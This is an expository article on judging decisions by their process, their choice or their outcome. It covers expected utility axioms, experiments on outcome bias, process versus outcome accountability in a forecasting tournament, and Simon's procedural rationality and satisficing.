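# Evaluating How Decisions Are Made Instead of Which Choices Result

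## Outcomes, choices and processes

People can evaluate a decision by its outcome, the choice itself, or the process that led to it. The outcome is what happens after the decision, including anything due to luck. The choice is the option the person picked, considered apart from how they reached it and how it turned out. The decision process is the steps that led to the choice: how the person framed the problem, what they looked up, whom they consulted, how they weighed what they found, and what rule they used to decide. A procedure is a process that someone sets in advance, such as a hospital protocol or a voting rule.

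Whether to judge outcomes, choices or processes is a practical question as well as a philosophical one. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock write in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* that managers in companies and public agencies often have to choose between holding people accountable for their efforts and for their results.

### Three doctors

Suppose treatment A saves 90 of every 100 patients with a certain illness, treatment B saves 60, and the treatments are otherwise alike. Three doctors each treat one patient with this illness.

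| Doctor | Process | Choice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lind | Examines the patient and reads the trial results | A | The patient dies |
| Moreau | Guesses | B | The patient lives |
| Okafor | Guesses | A | The patient lives |

Moreau had a better outcome than Lind. Lind and Okafor made equally good choices, and Moreau made a worse one. Only Lind used a good process. The worse choice will sometimes have the better outcome. If one patient receives A, which has a 10% chance of death, and another receives B, which has a 60% chance of survival, the patient on A will die and the patient on B will live in 6 pairs out of 100 (0.1 × 0.6).

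Okafor's case is difficult because Okafor gave the better treatment and saved the patient, and so can only be criticized for guessing. A doctor who tosses a coin between A and B will save 75 patients in 100 on average, while a doctor who reads the trials and follows them will save 90. One patient's outcome can't reveal that difference.

Outcomes are also hard to use as a measure of decisions. The ELITE Leadership Institute's *What's a Good Decision?* (2016), a short text for managers, points out that results may arrive late and that we see only the results of the option someone chose. We cannot know, for example, whether B would have saved Lind's patient.

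### Expected utility and two of its axioms

It was easy to call A the better choice because the treatments differed in only one respect. Expected utility theory is the standard account for harder cases. A utility is a number that represents how strongly a person prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome given the act. According to the theory, a person should choose the act with the highest expected utility.

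The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry without an umbrella is worth 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

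If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the advice changes to leaving it. The advice therefore depends on how much a person prefers one outcome to another, as well as on which outcome they prefer.

One argument for choosing in this way appeals to axioms of choice behaviour, which are consistency conditions on a person's preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that a person's preferences among lotteries satisfy four of these conditions exactly when some assignment of utilities represents that person as maximising expected utility. Two of the conditions are completeness (the person can compare any two options) and continuity (roughly, no outcome is so bad that the person would refuse every gamble containing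 it, however small its chance). Most of the debate has been about the other two, transitivity and independence.

Transitivity means that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Consider a driver who compares cars by whatever feature stands out. Car B is faster than car A, car C is safer than car B, and car A is prettier than car C. If the driver prefers B to A, C to B and A to C on these grounds, the preferences form a cycle and violate transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the usual objection to such cycles, the money pump. The driver owns A, swaps it for B, swaps B for C, and then pays a little to swap C for A. Each trade looked fine at the time, but the driver now has the original car and less money. Gustafsson (2022) defends every axiom of expected utility theory with money-pump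 arguments.

The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that there is no reason to expect transitivity where different features matter in different comparisons. John Broome replies that "better than" is transitive by its meaning, and that a fully described car does not become more or less desirable because of the other cars in the showroom. A driver who foresees the whole series of trades could also avoid the money pump by making a plan and sticking to it. Philosophers call this strategy resolute choice, and Gustafsson gives a chapter to arguing against it.

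Independence is the condition that a comparison between two gambles should depend only on where they differ. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known test of it in the 1950s. In the encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of a hundred tickets.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
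| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 and also prefer L3 to L4. But L1 and L2 pay the same on tickets 35 to 100, and so do L3 and L4. On the other tickets, L1 pays the same as L3, and L2 pays the same as L4. Under independence, anyone who prefers L2 to L1 should therefore prefer L4 to L3. If the utility of $0 is 0, preferring L2 to L1 requires that 0.34 times the utility of $2,400 exceed 0.33 times the utility of $2,500. Preferring L3 to L4 requires the reverse, so no utilities fit both preferences.

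People who have these preferences can defend them. L2 offers $2,400 for certain, and it seems foolish to risk getting nothing for another hundred dollars. Neither L3 nor L4 offers a sure gain to give up. Whether this defence succeeds is still in dispute.

### Three kinds of claim and two points in time

Different kinds of claims about Allais's lotteries are easy to confuse. Baron (2012), in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, sorts such claims into three kinds. Normative claims set the standard for evaluation, for example that a rational person's preferences satisfy independence. Descriptive claims report and explain what people do, for example that many prefer L2 and L3. Prescriptive claims concern how to help people do better, for example that people should cover the common column before comparing two gambles.

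Baron separates these for two reasons. If we assume that people are rational and derive the standard from what they do, we will conclude that they are rational and need no help. If we instead treat the standard as a procedure to follow, it may defeat its own purpose, because a person who works out every expected utility may lose more from the delay than from using a rough rule of thumb.

Baron also observes that most normative models in his field do not specify procedures. Expected utility theory, for example, ranks options, so someone who picks the top option on a whim satisfies it as well as someone who picks it after a long calculation. Both Lind and Okafor therefore meet the theory's standard. To find fault with Okafor, we need a standard for deliberation itself, which the economist Herbert Simon called procedural rationality.

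The other distinction is between ex ante and ex post evaluation. An ex ante evaluation uses only what someone could have known before the result, while an ex post evaluation also uses what came to light afterwards. Suppose a post-mortem finds that Lind's patient had a rare allergy that made A lethal. B was the better treatment for this patient ex post, but A was better ex ante because there was no sign of the allergy and no test for it.

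In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) hold that the quality of a decision should be judged ex ante, without regard to information that becomes available only afterwards. They quote the psychologist Ward Edwards, who calls a decision "a bet" that we should evaluate by the stakes and the odds. Their experiments study people's failure to do this, known as outcome bias.

"What someone could have known" is ambiguous, though. Moreau had not read the trials. Given what Moreau knew, B may have looked as good as A, and an evaluator who considers only that knowledge will have to excuse the choice. Most of us would say that Moreau should have read the trials. That is a criticism of the search for information, and therefore of the process, so even an ex ante verdict on a choice tends to involve judging the process.

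### Why single choices are hard to judge

One might still hope to judge choices and leave processes alone. The trouble is that a choice, seen from outside, reveals rather little.

*Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) imagines a person who receives the files of two candidates, piled alphabetically, and picks candidate A without reading either file, simply out of a liking for taking the top one. An observer would naturally infer from this choice that the person thinks A is the better candidate. Similarly, in the umbrella example, a walker who takes the umbrella and one who leaves it may both be right, even if they agree about the weather and rank the outcomes alike.

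Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, argue that choices alone can never reveal which situations make people better off, even with unlimited observations of perfectly rational people. One of their examples is a person who takes candy whenever candy and an apple are on offer, but who would be happier with only an apple and no temptation. Letting her decide beforehand whether candy will be available might reveal this, but she may find it humiliating to restrict herself. Then she will never remove the candy herself, and her choices will not show that she would be glad if somebody else did.

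Beliefs are as hard to observe as goals. *Revealed mistakes and revealed preferences* gives the example of a man betting on a coin. After six heads in a row, he arranges to receive blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, he does the opposite. He may wrongly believe that a streak is due to end, and have put the berries he prefers on the result he thinks is more likely. Or he may just enjoy betting on a change, in which case we can't tell from his bets which berries he prefers.

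Baron (1996), in *Norm-endorsement utilitarianism and the nature of utility*, holds that asking people what they want is the better way to measure their goals, and that a conflict between someone's goals and their choices is prima facie evidence that the choices are wrong. Kőszegi and Rabin do not want economists to give up on inference from choices, and they think the usual assumptions are good enough in many cases. But they insist that these are assumptions about psychology, which have to come from somewhere other than the choices themselves.

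Consistency also does not show that a person is choosing well. Rubinstein and Salant describe a man who knows clearly what would make him happy but, because of a fault in his mental "operating system", always picks the option that makes him least happy. His choices are perfectly consistent, because they maximise a preference ordering that is the reverse of his own. An evaluator who applied only the axioms would pass him. The evaluator would also pass a person whose choices consistently serve a cruel or silly aim, since normative decision theory in its usual form sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable.

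People who have all the facts can still disagree about the right answer, sometimes because their values differ. If every survivor of treatment A lost their voice, a singer might reasonably prefer B. People also disagree about expected utility theory itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to the theory, calls it the prevailing account of instrumental rationality but lists four major challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that can't easily be compared, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. An evaluator who marks down everyone with Allais's preferences is therefore taking a side in an unresolved dispute.

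### Two reasons to judge the process

These difficulties make it attractive to evaluate the process, but they do not explain why anyone should care about it. There are two reasons to care, and they can diverge.

One reason to evaluate how decisions are made is instrumental, since good processes tend to produce good choices. *Beyond expected utility* (1994), an article in *Psychological Bulletin*, makes this argument against psychologists who grade decisions by their fit with expected utility theory. It proposes that researchers identify the processes that tend to lead to desirable outcomes. The instrumental reason favors Lind's reading over Okafor's guess only if reading saves more patients than guessing.

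De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, ran three studies in which people made judgments from several cues. Holding people accountable for their process rather than their outcomes consistently improved their judgments in relatively simple tasks, but not in more complex tasks, where the cues had to be read as a configuration. An evaluator who demands a careful process in order to get better results therefore needs evidence that it produces them in the task at hand.

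The other reason is that the process may matter in itself. Imagine two hospitals that give the same treatments to the same kinds of patient, with the same results. In one, the doctors ask patients what they want, and in the other they don't. If the second hospital wrongs its patients, it does so by not asking them, since the treatments and survival rates are the same. Kőszegi and Rabin's work offers a modest version of this idea, in which a person's well-being may depend on the options they chose from as well as on what they ended up with. A stronger version is that the hospital owes its patients a say whether or not having one makes them happier. Evidence about survival rates could never refute that claim, though someone might still object if giving patients a say led to too many deaths.

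Anyone who judges processes for either reason has to explain what makes a process acceptable, which is different from whether people accept it. Moreau's patients may go along with the guesswork because they don't know Moreau is guessing, and they would have good reason to object if they knew. When a decision binds many people who disagree, the question is whether the decision is legitimate, meaning whether those who would have chosen otherwise have reason to treat it as binding.

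A choice that came out of an acceptable process may no longer be defensible when more is known. Lind's choice of A was justified at the time. Once the allergy is known, giving A to a second patient with the same allergy would be indefensible, but this does not mean that Lind did anything wrong the first time. New arguments can also undermine a choice. A colleague might persuade Lind that survival was too narrow a measure of success without presenting any new facts. Expected utility theory offers little help here because it takes beliefs and desires as given. In *A formal framework for deliberated judgment*, Cailloux and Meinard (2018) object that decision theory almost entirely ignores arguments and justifications, which philosophers have studied at length. They propose adding decision-makers' attitudes towards arguments and counter-arguments to the theory.

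## What a bad result says about a decision

Lind read the trials and chose the better treatment, but the patient died. A hospital manager who knows all this, including the 10% risk of death, may still judge the decision more harshly than if the patient had lived. This is outcome bias, in which a result changes someone's evaluation of a decision even though it isn't evidence of how good the decision was.

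Hindsight bias is a mistake about how likely a result seemed beforehand. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read a scenario and estimate the probabilities of several possible outcomes. He told some of them what had happened and asked what probabilities people without that knowledge would give. They overestimated how likely such people found the outcome that occurred. A manager with hindsight bias would insist that the danger in Lind's case had been obvious and well above 10%, while one with only outcome bias would accept the 10% but still judge Lind's decision more harshly because of the bad result. An evaluator can make both mistakes at once, which is a concern when a court decides after an accident whether someone was negligent.

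### Experiments on outcome bias

To isolate outcome bias, a researcher has to tell people everything the decision maker knew, so that they can't take the result as evidence of something they weren't told. Baron and Hershey did this by stating the odds. They gave 20 students 15 medical cases, including one about a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in another the man dies. Two other versions have the same outcomes, but the man makes the decision himself.

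The students rated the quality of the thinking behind each decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). Each student saw every version, and many said they remembered an earlier rating and repeated it. Even so, when two cases differed only in the result, students rated the success higher in 44% of pairs and the failure higher in 9%.

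Twenty students are too few for a precise estimate. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case online with 692 people. Each person read only one version and had to correctly answer questions about the risk and the result before rating the decision.

| Who decided | Study | Mean rating after success | Mean rating after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
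| Physician | Baron and Hershey | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Physician | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | Baron and Hershey | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Patient | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.76 | 0.90 |

On this scale, 2 means "correct, all things considered" and 0 means the decision and its opposite are equally good. A failed operation therefore moved the rating of the physician's decision most of the way from 2 to 0. The gap in the replication was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician decided and 0.77 when the patient did. The original estimates were 0.53 and 0.21, and the second was too imprecise to rule out zero. The two studies' figures are only roughly comparable, because people who see both versions tend to keep their ratings close together. Neither study had a group that rated the decision without hearing a result, so we can't tell how much of the gap is credit for success and how much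 is blame for failure.

Participants may not have believed the story as written. Real physicians know things about their patients that a short description leaves out, so the death may have suggested that this one had missed something. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take either $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Even when he took the $200, the gamble's result affected the ratings, which averaged 15.1 if he would have lost and 9.3 if he would have won.

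In the final experiment, 111 students imagined that another student would choose decks of cards for both of them. Each red card would win both of them $20. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown composition. In one condition, the other student drew from the mystery deck, won, switched to the ordinary deck and won again. In another, the student drew from the mystery deck, lost, switched and lost again. Switching makes more sense after a black card than after a red one, because a black card is some evidence that the mystery deck has few red cards. The student who lost therefore made the better decision. But after the two wins, 13 of 29 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them again and 1 became less willing. After the two losses, 3 of 29 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

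Baron and Hershey suggest several causes. People usually do well to suspect a bad decision behind a bad result, and they may apply this rule too widely. A death also draws attention to the argument against operating, although the study's measurements supported this explanation in only some cases. Some people also treat luck as a trait. One participant wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions."

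It is less clear that people are violating their own standards. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students in the first experiment whether results should affect their ratings. Seven said no but showed the bias anyway. In the replication, only 44 people said they should not take the outcome into account, and the average answer in every group was above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Those 44 still gave higher ratings after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96), so they did contradict themselves. Some of the others may have taken "the outcome" to mean the prospects the patient faced, which should count. But if most of them meant that the result itself should count, their ratings fit their standard, and anyone who calls them biased has to argue that the standard is wrong.

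### When a result is evidence

Judging by results is often reasonable. We seldom know exactly how someone made a decision, and people who decide well succeed more often than people who decide badly, so a result is some evidence about the decision. Baron and Hershey accept this. They observe that we don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well, and they object only to evaluators using results when they already have the relevant information. They returned to the question in *Judgment by outcomes: When is it justified?* (Hershey and Baron, 1992). According to a reply by Lipshitz (1995), also titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, they criticized existing research for failing to establish that judging by outcomes is a bias.

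A simple calculation shows how much one result can tell us. Suppose careful deciders succeed 80% of the time, careless ones succeed 50% of the time, and half of all deciders are careful. Out of 200 deciders, the 100 careful ones will have 80 successes and 20 failures, and the 100 careless ones will have 50 of each. There are 70 failures in all, and 20 of them belong to careful deciders. After a failure, then, the chance that the decider was careful falls from 50% to 20/70, or about 29%. There are 130 successes, of which 80 belong to careful deciders, so after a success the chance rises to about 62%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer for a failure:

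P(careful | failure) = P(failure | careful) × P(careful) / P(failure) = 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.35 ≈ 0.29

The failure moves the estimate further than the success does because failures are rarer here. The difference is even larger for Lind's illness, where doctors who read the trials succeed 90% of the time and those who toss a coin succeed 75% of the time. If half of doctors read the trials, a death lowers the chance that the doctor was a reader to 29%, but a recovery raises it only to 55%. This gives some support to investigating disasters and leaving successes alone, although doing so will miss a good deal of carelessness.

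Suppose that the judge watched the decider at work and knows that the decider was careful. The prior probability that the decider was careful is then 1, and the probability after a failure is still (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1. If the judge knows that the decider was careless, the probability stays at 0 whatever the result. The result mattered in the first calculation only because it helped the judge to guess at the process. A judge who already knows everything about how the decider reached the decision, including what information was available, learns nothing more about the process from the result. The participants in Baron and Hershey's experiments were supposed to have this knowledge.

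Even a judge in that position can learn something about the world from the result. If the evidence for treatment A had been thin, a death would be a reason to trust A a little less with the next patient. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing from a deck of cards. You learn something from each draw if you don't know what proportion of the cards are red, but not if the deck is an ordinary, well-shuffled one, because you already know the proportion. Anything learned from the result has no bearing on whether the earlier choice was a good one, since nobody could have used it at the time.

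Lipshitz objects that Hershey and Baron's criticism rests on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning from "if the decision was careless, it failed" and "it failed" to "it was careless". The calculation above avoids the fallacy because it also takes into account how often careful deciders fail and how many deciders are careful. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 deciders are careful. They will have 190 failures, and the 50 careless ones will have 25. A failure lowers the chance that the decider was careful from 95% to 88%. But an evaluator who ignored those two figures and concluded from each failure that the decider had been careless would be wrong almost nine times in ten.

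A series of results is much better evidence than a single one. With the original figures, each success multiplies the odds that the decider is careful by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each failure multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Someone who succeeds in 8 decisions out of 10 has an 87% probability of being careful, and someone who succeeds in 5 out of 10 has a probability of about 10%. This assumes that the decisions were equally hard and that luck in one was unrelated to luck in another. A chief executive who makes one large acquisition in ten years will never make enough of them to be judged this way.

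Rating a decision is also different from deciding how much to blame or punish someone. Baron and Hershey think it generally makes sense to punish people more for worse consequences, partly because it is hard to find out what a person knew, and the damage is a clue to whether that person was negligent. The philosophical problem of moral luck is whether luck should affect blame even when we know all the facts.

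### Answering for the process or for the results

Organisations rarely have someone watching every decision, so they ask people to account for their decisions afterwards. *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) defines accountability as who must answer to whom, for what, and under which ground rules. Under process accountability, people expect to justify how they went about a task, and their superiors don't hold the result against them. Under outcome accountability, people answer only for the result.

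Researchers on judgment have mostly favored holding people accountable for their process rather than their results. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) cites Simonson and Staw (1992) for the concern that people who must answer for results are more likely to keep putting money into a failing project because of what they have already spent. It also cites Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), whose subjects judged other people's attitudes, for the concern that outcome accountability makes people think in less complex ways. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compare outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, since it demands success without advice on how to succeed. However, a nursing review, *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022), treats accountability for outcomes in particular as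 the foundation of safe practice.

Chang and colleagues point out that most of the earlier experiments lasted a single session, used stable tasks to which the experimenters knew the answers, and gave people little chance to learn from their results. Their experiment ran from August 2014 to June 2015 in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, the US intelligence research agency. The 1,850 participants could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015, and could revise their forecasts until each question closed. They all took a 90-minute forecasting course, which taught them, for example, to look up how often similar events had happened. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their accuracy, their process, or both equally.

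Half of the process score was based on behavior that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years of the tournament, such as updating forecasts often and following links to news stories. For the other half, forecasters from outside the experiment rated participants' written explanations on usefulness and on how well they applied the training. An average of about 11 people rated each explanation.

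The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. If someone gives an event a 75% chance and it occurs, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5, and the worst possible forecast scores 2.

When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the group accountable for accuracy scored 0.277, the group accountable for process scored 0.330, and the group accountable for both scored 0.297. The gap between the accuracy and process groups was 0.23 standard deviations, and it grew during the season. Among individual forecasters, the difference was much smaller, about 0.018 on the Brier score, and it disappeared on another measure of error. Individuals in the two groups did about equally well on the early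 questions, but those in the accuracy group did better on the later ones.

A separate comparison suggests that holding forecasters accountable for results was also better than not holding them accountable at all. Forecasters who were not accountable for anything scored 0.411, while a group accountable for accuracy scored 0.282 (lower is better). This is weaker evidence because the two groups were not well matched and the unaccountable forecasters had no training. But training alone probably doesn't explain the gap, since untrained forecasters who were accountable for accuracy did as well as trained ones.

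The main comparison does not show which kind of accountability is better in general. Forecasters in the accuracy group received a score each time one of their questions closed, about three times a month. Those in the process group learned how the questions had turned out and received monthly process scores, but they saw their accuracy scores only after the season ended. Some of the accuracy group's advantage may therefore have come from better feedback. Chang and colleagues also concede that they tested only one version of each system and that better guidelines might have helped the process group. Few jobs offer more than a hundred questions with clear answers in under a year.

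The type of task seems to matter too. Process accountability helped only with the simpler tasks that De Langhe and colleagues tested, and they think this is because it improves analytical thinking, in which people work out how much each cue should count. It helps less with tasks that people solve by comparing a new case with cases they remember, for reasons that Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) say are still unclear. The least encouraging evidence comes from *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a doctoral dissertation under Philip Tetlock, one of Chang's co-authors. It reports that accountability generally did not improve performance on politically charged tasks or tasks where chance played a large part, and sometimes made it worse.

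### Process for show

The main objection to judging people on their process is that they will learn to perform it for show. A doctor who has to document a review of the evidence can choose on a hunch and write the documentation afterward. People may also follow the standard method when they can see that it doesn't fit the case, because it gives them an excuse if things go wrong. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, call this error excessive conformity and contrast it with straying too far from the rules. Chang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people held accountable for following well-defined guidelines tended to conform because it took little effort.

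*Do the Right Thing*, a study of accountability among managers, found that having to justify a decision can lead managers to stress information that their constituency finds acceptable over information that is more accurate. In an advertising agency, for example, researchers are likely to favor numbers, while the creative department is likely to favor empathy and personal judgment. A manager who must give reasons to one of these groups may rely more on the method that group already prefers. The manager may really use that method, but having to justify the decision does not make the method more suitable.

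The forecasting tournament partly tests the objection. Forecasters in the process group had an incentive to say they were following the guidelines, which they could do by tagging their own comments. If much of this tagging had been for show, we would expect the tags to correlate less strongly with accuracy in the process group than in the others. Chang and colleagues found that forecasters who reported using the guidelines were more accurate, and that the link was equally strong in all three groups.

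Raters changed their own forecasts after reading 10.6% of the process group's written explanations and 8.2% of the accuracy group's. They gained about as much from each change when they followed the process group as when they followed the accuracy group, and 85% of all changes were improvements. They should have gained less from the process group's explanations if that group had only learned to sound convincing. So its explanations were useful to other people, even though its own forecasts were worse. But faking good reasoning was harder in the tournament than it is for an employee who fills in a known checklist for a busy manager, because participants did not know exactly which behavior counted towards their scores and the raters wanted help with their own forecasts.

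Results become useful again when people can fake a good process. If all 100 careful deciders among the 200 file a thorough report, and 60 of the careless ones file a report that looks just as good, a judge who sees a good report should put the chance that the decider was careful at 100/160, or about 63%. If the decision then fails, that chance drops to 40%, because 20 of the careful deciders with good reports fail and 30 of the careless ones do. A judge who treated the report as full knowledge of the process would ignore the failure and be too generous. Baron and Hershey similarly say that judging by results is most useful when people have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew.

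This is a reason to ask about both the process and the results. In the tournament, individuals held accountable for both were about as accurate as those held accountable for accuracy alone, and their explanations changed raters' forecasts 9.9% of the time, nearly as often as the process group's did. Chang and colleagues tested only an equal weighting, and they suggest that the right balance depends partly on how reliably following the process well produces good results.

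## Good procedures for a single decision maker

Herbert Simon's standard for good decision processes is meant for people with limited time, information and ability to calculate.

### Simon's two kinds of rationality

In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon calls behavior substantively rational when it suits a person's goals within the limits of the situation, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. Economists mostly used "rational" in the first sense and psychologists in the second, and he thought this difference was why they paid so little attention to each other's work.

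One of his examples is finding the cheapest diet that supplies enough protein, vitamins and minerals and an acceptable number of calories. Once we know what the foods cost and contain, the answer depends only on the shopper's goal. A shopper who picks that diet by filling a basket at random is substantively rational but, like Okafor, not procedurally rational.

The method matters more when nobody can work out the best answer. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has roughly 60 quadrillion possible routes. Simon argues that prescribing the best option is pointless if no procedure can find it with acceptable effort. The salesman needs an efficient way to find a good route. Mathematicians have since found the shortest tour for some maps with tens of thousands of cities, but their methods are little help to someone with a road atlas and an hour to plan. Whether a procedure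 is good therefore depends on who is using it and with what tools.

Chess players are in the same position as the salesman. Simon describes research in which expert players seldom considered as many as 100 branches before making a move. They relied on remembered patterns of pieces and stopped looking when they found a move that was good enough. Managers also need procedures more than a description of the best choice. After the Second World War, several large American companies invited economists to spend a month or more in their offices. According to Simon, the economists found that managers needed ways to estimate marginal cost and marginal revenue, not advice to set them equal. For example, managers needed a way to estimate how much an extra dollar of advertising would bring in.

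Simon (1978) argued in the *Bell Journal of Economics* that economists, who had mostly studied what people decide, had growing reason to study how they decide, especially under uncertainty. *Rationality as Process and as Product of Thought* (Simon, 1978) defined procedural rationality more definitely, as the effectiveness of the procedures people use to choose, given the powers and limits of human thought. The word "effectiveness" suggests that what makes deliberation appropriate has to do with its results, which the phrase "appropriate deliberation" does not specify.

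### Searching until an option is good enough

Simon's best-known procedure is satisficing. A satisficer examines options one at a time and takes the first that meets an aspiration level, a standard for what is good enough. *Boundedly Rational Decision-Making under Certainty and Uncertainty* (2016) traces the idea to a paper Simon published in 1955, in which people use the aspiration level to decide when to stop spending effort on deliberation.

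Suppose someone is selling a piano. Each offer is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for $1,000. The seller has to place a $20 advertisement to get each offer, so each offer costs 0.02. Buyers keep their offers open while the seller looks for a better one.

If the best offer so far is x, the next offer will be higher with probability 1 − x, and a higher offer will exceed x by (1 − x)/2 on average. The expected gain from seeing one more offer is therefore (1 − x)²/2, a simple case of the value of information. This gain equals the cost of 0.02 per offer when (1 − x)² = 0.04, or x = 0.8. The seller should keep looking until an offer reaches 0.8 and then accept it. One offer in five is that high, so the seller will see five offers on average and pay 0.1 for them. The accepted offer will average 0.9, so the seller will net 0.8 on average.

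| Accept the first offer of at least | Average number of offers | Average accepted offer | Average cost | Average net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.40 | 0.575 |

Suppose the seller accepts 0.81 and then learns that the next buyer would have offered 0.95. Waiting would have brought in 0.12 more after the cost of another advertisement, but accepting was still right. The seller had to decide before seeing the next offer, so could only follow a rule that treats every offer of 0.81 alike. We should assess that rule, which does better on average than any other, rather than the single acceptance. An evaluator who says the seller should have waited is recommending the rule "accept unless the next offer is much better", which nobody could have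 followed.

The procedure is good partly because the seller looks at offers one at a time. A seller who had to decide in advance how many offers to collect would do best with six and net only about 0.74.

The piano seller calculated the aspiration level from known odds and costs. Simon's satisficers often know neither, so they set a level from experience and adjust it. A rough guess is good enough here, since any level from 0.6 to 0.9 nets at least 0.75. But a seller who holds out for 0.99 will, on average, see 100 offers and spend $2,000 on advertisements to sell the piano for $995. Satisficers therefore need to notice when their aspirations are too high and lower them.

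### What a good process includes

A stopping rule is enough when the options arrive one by one and the person can tell how good each is. Most decisions require more. In *Beyond expected utility*, Deborah Frisch and Robert Clemen give a broader account. They argue that the usual arguments for expected utility theory do not justify using it to measure decision quality. They would ask whether and how people evaluate the possible consequences of their options, how accurately they identify all the relevant consequences, and how they make the final choice.

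Suppose a graduate compares two jobs by salary and location and never thinks to ask about the hours. Her preferences can still satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory, because the theory takes the list of outcomes as given. A second graduate finds out the salary, location and hours and weighs them against each other, but has Allais's preferences over gambles, which violate the axioms. The first graduate is the better decision maker by the axioms, but the second is better by Frisch and Clemen's questions and is much less likely to be miserable in the new job.

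Decision analysts, who advise organisations on difficult choices, often work from six elements of a good decision. *Decision Quality* (2016), by Carl Spetzler and his colleagues, lists them as an appropriate frame, creative alternatives, relevant and reliable information, clear values and trade-offs, sound reasoning, and commitment to action. Some of these come before any comparison of options. A company that asks which of two factories to close may weigh the evidence correctly and still decide badly because it never considered keeping both open and cutting costs elsewhere.

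Doing all of this thoroughly takes time, and people sometimes decide better when they leave things out. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* discusses recent methods for deciding under deep uncertainty, where nobody can assign reliable probabilities to what will happen. These methods leave out some relevant information to highlight the most important, but they involve close attention to how people search and how they build and revise their models. An evaluator therefore can't judge a process by how much information went into it.

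### Whether people use procedures for harder choices

If a person can describe how they chose, other people can check the process. Arrieta and Nielsen (2024), in *Procedural Decision-Making In The Face Of Complexity*, tested whether people choose in more describable ways when choices are more complex. They gave 1,508 people 25 choices between two lotteries. Some people saw only lotteries with two possible outcomes, others saw only lotteries with three, and others saw only lotteries with ten. At an unannounced point, participants had to write a message explaining how they had made their last five choices. Other participants then guessed those choices, some with the message and some without it. Both the writer and the guesser could earn $5 for a correct guess. Arrieta and Nielsen measured how describable a process was by how much the message improved the guesses.

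Without a message, guessers were right 53% to 56% of the time in all three groups. Messages raised their accuracy by 2.5 percentage points for two-outcome lotteries, 4.6 points for three-outcome lotteries and 12.0 points for ten-outcome lotteries. The difference between the increases for two and three outcomes could easily be due to chance, but the increase for ten outcomes was clear. These figures come from the choices on which people disagreed most, where a message could help most.

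In a separate experiment, 1,000 people chose from either two or six charities. They saw nine attributes of each charity, such as area of work and administrative expenses, but not its name. The guessers always saw two charities, so the choices they had to guess were equally hard in both groups. Messages improved the guesses by 9.3 points when the original choice was between two charities and by 14.7 points when it was among six. This difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.062). It was larger among people who wrote their message in the tenth round or later, as we would expect if procedures take time to develop.

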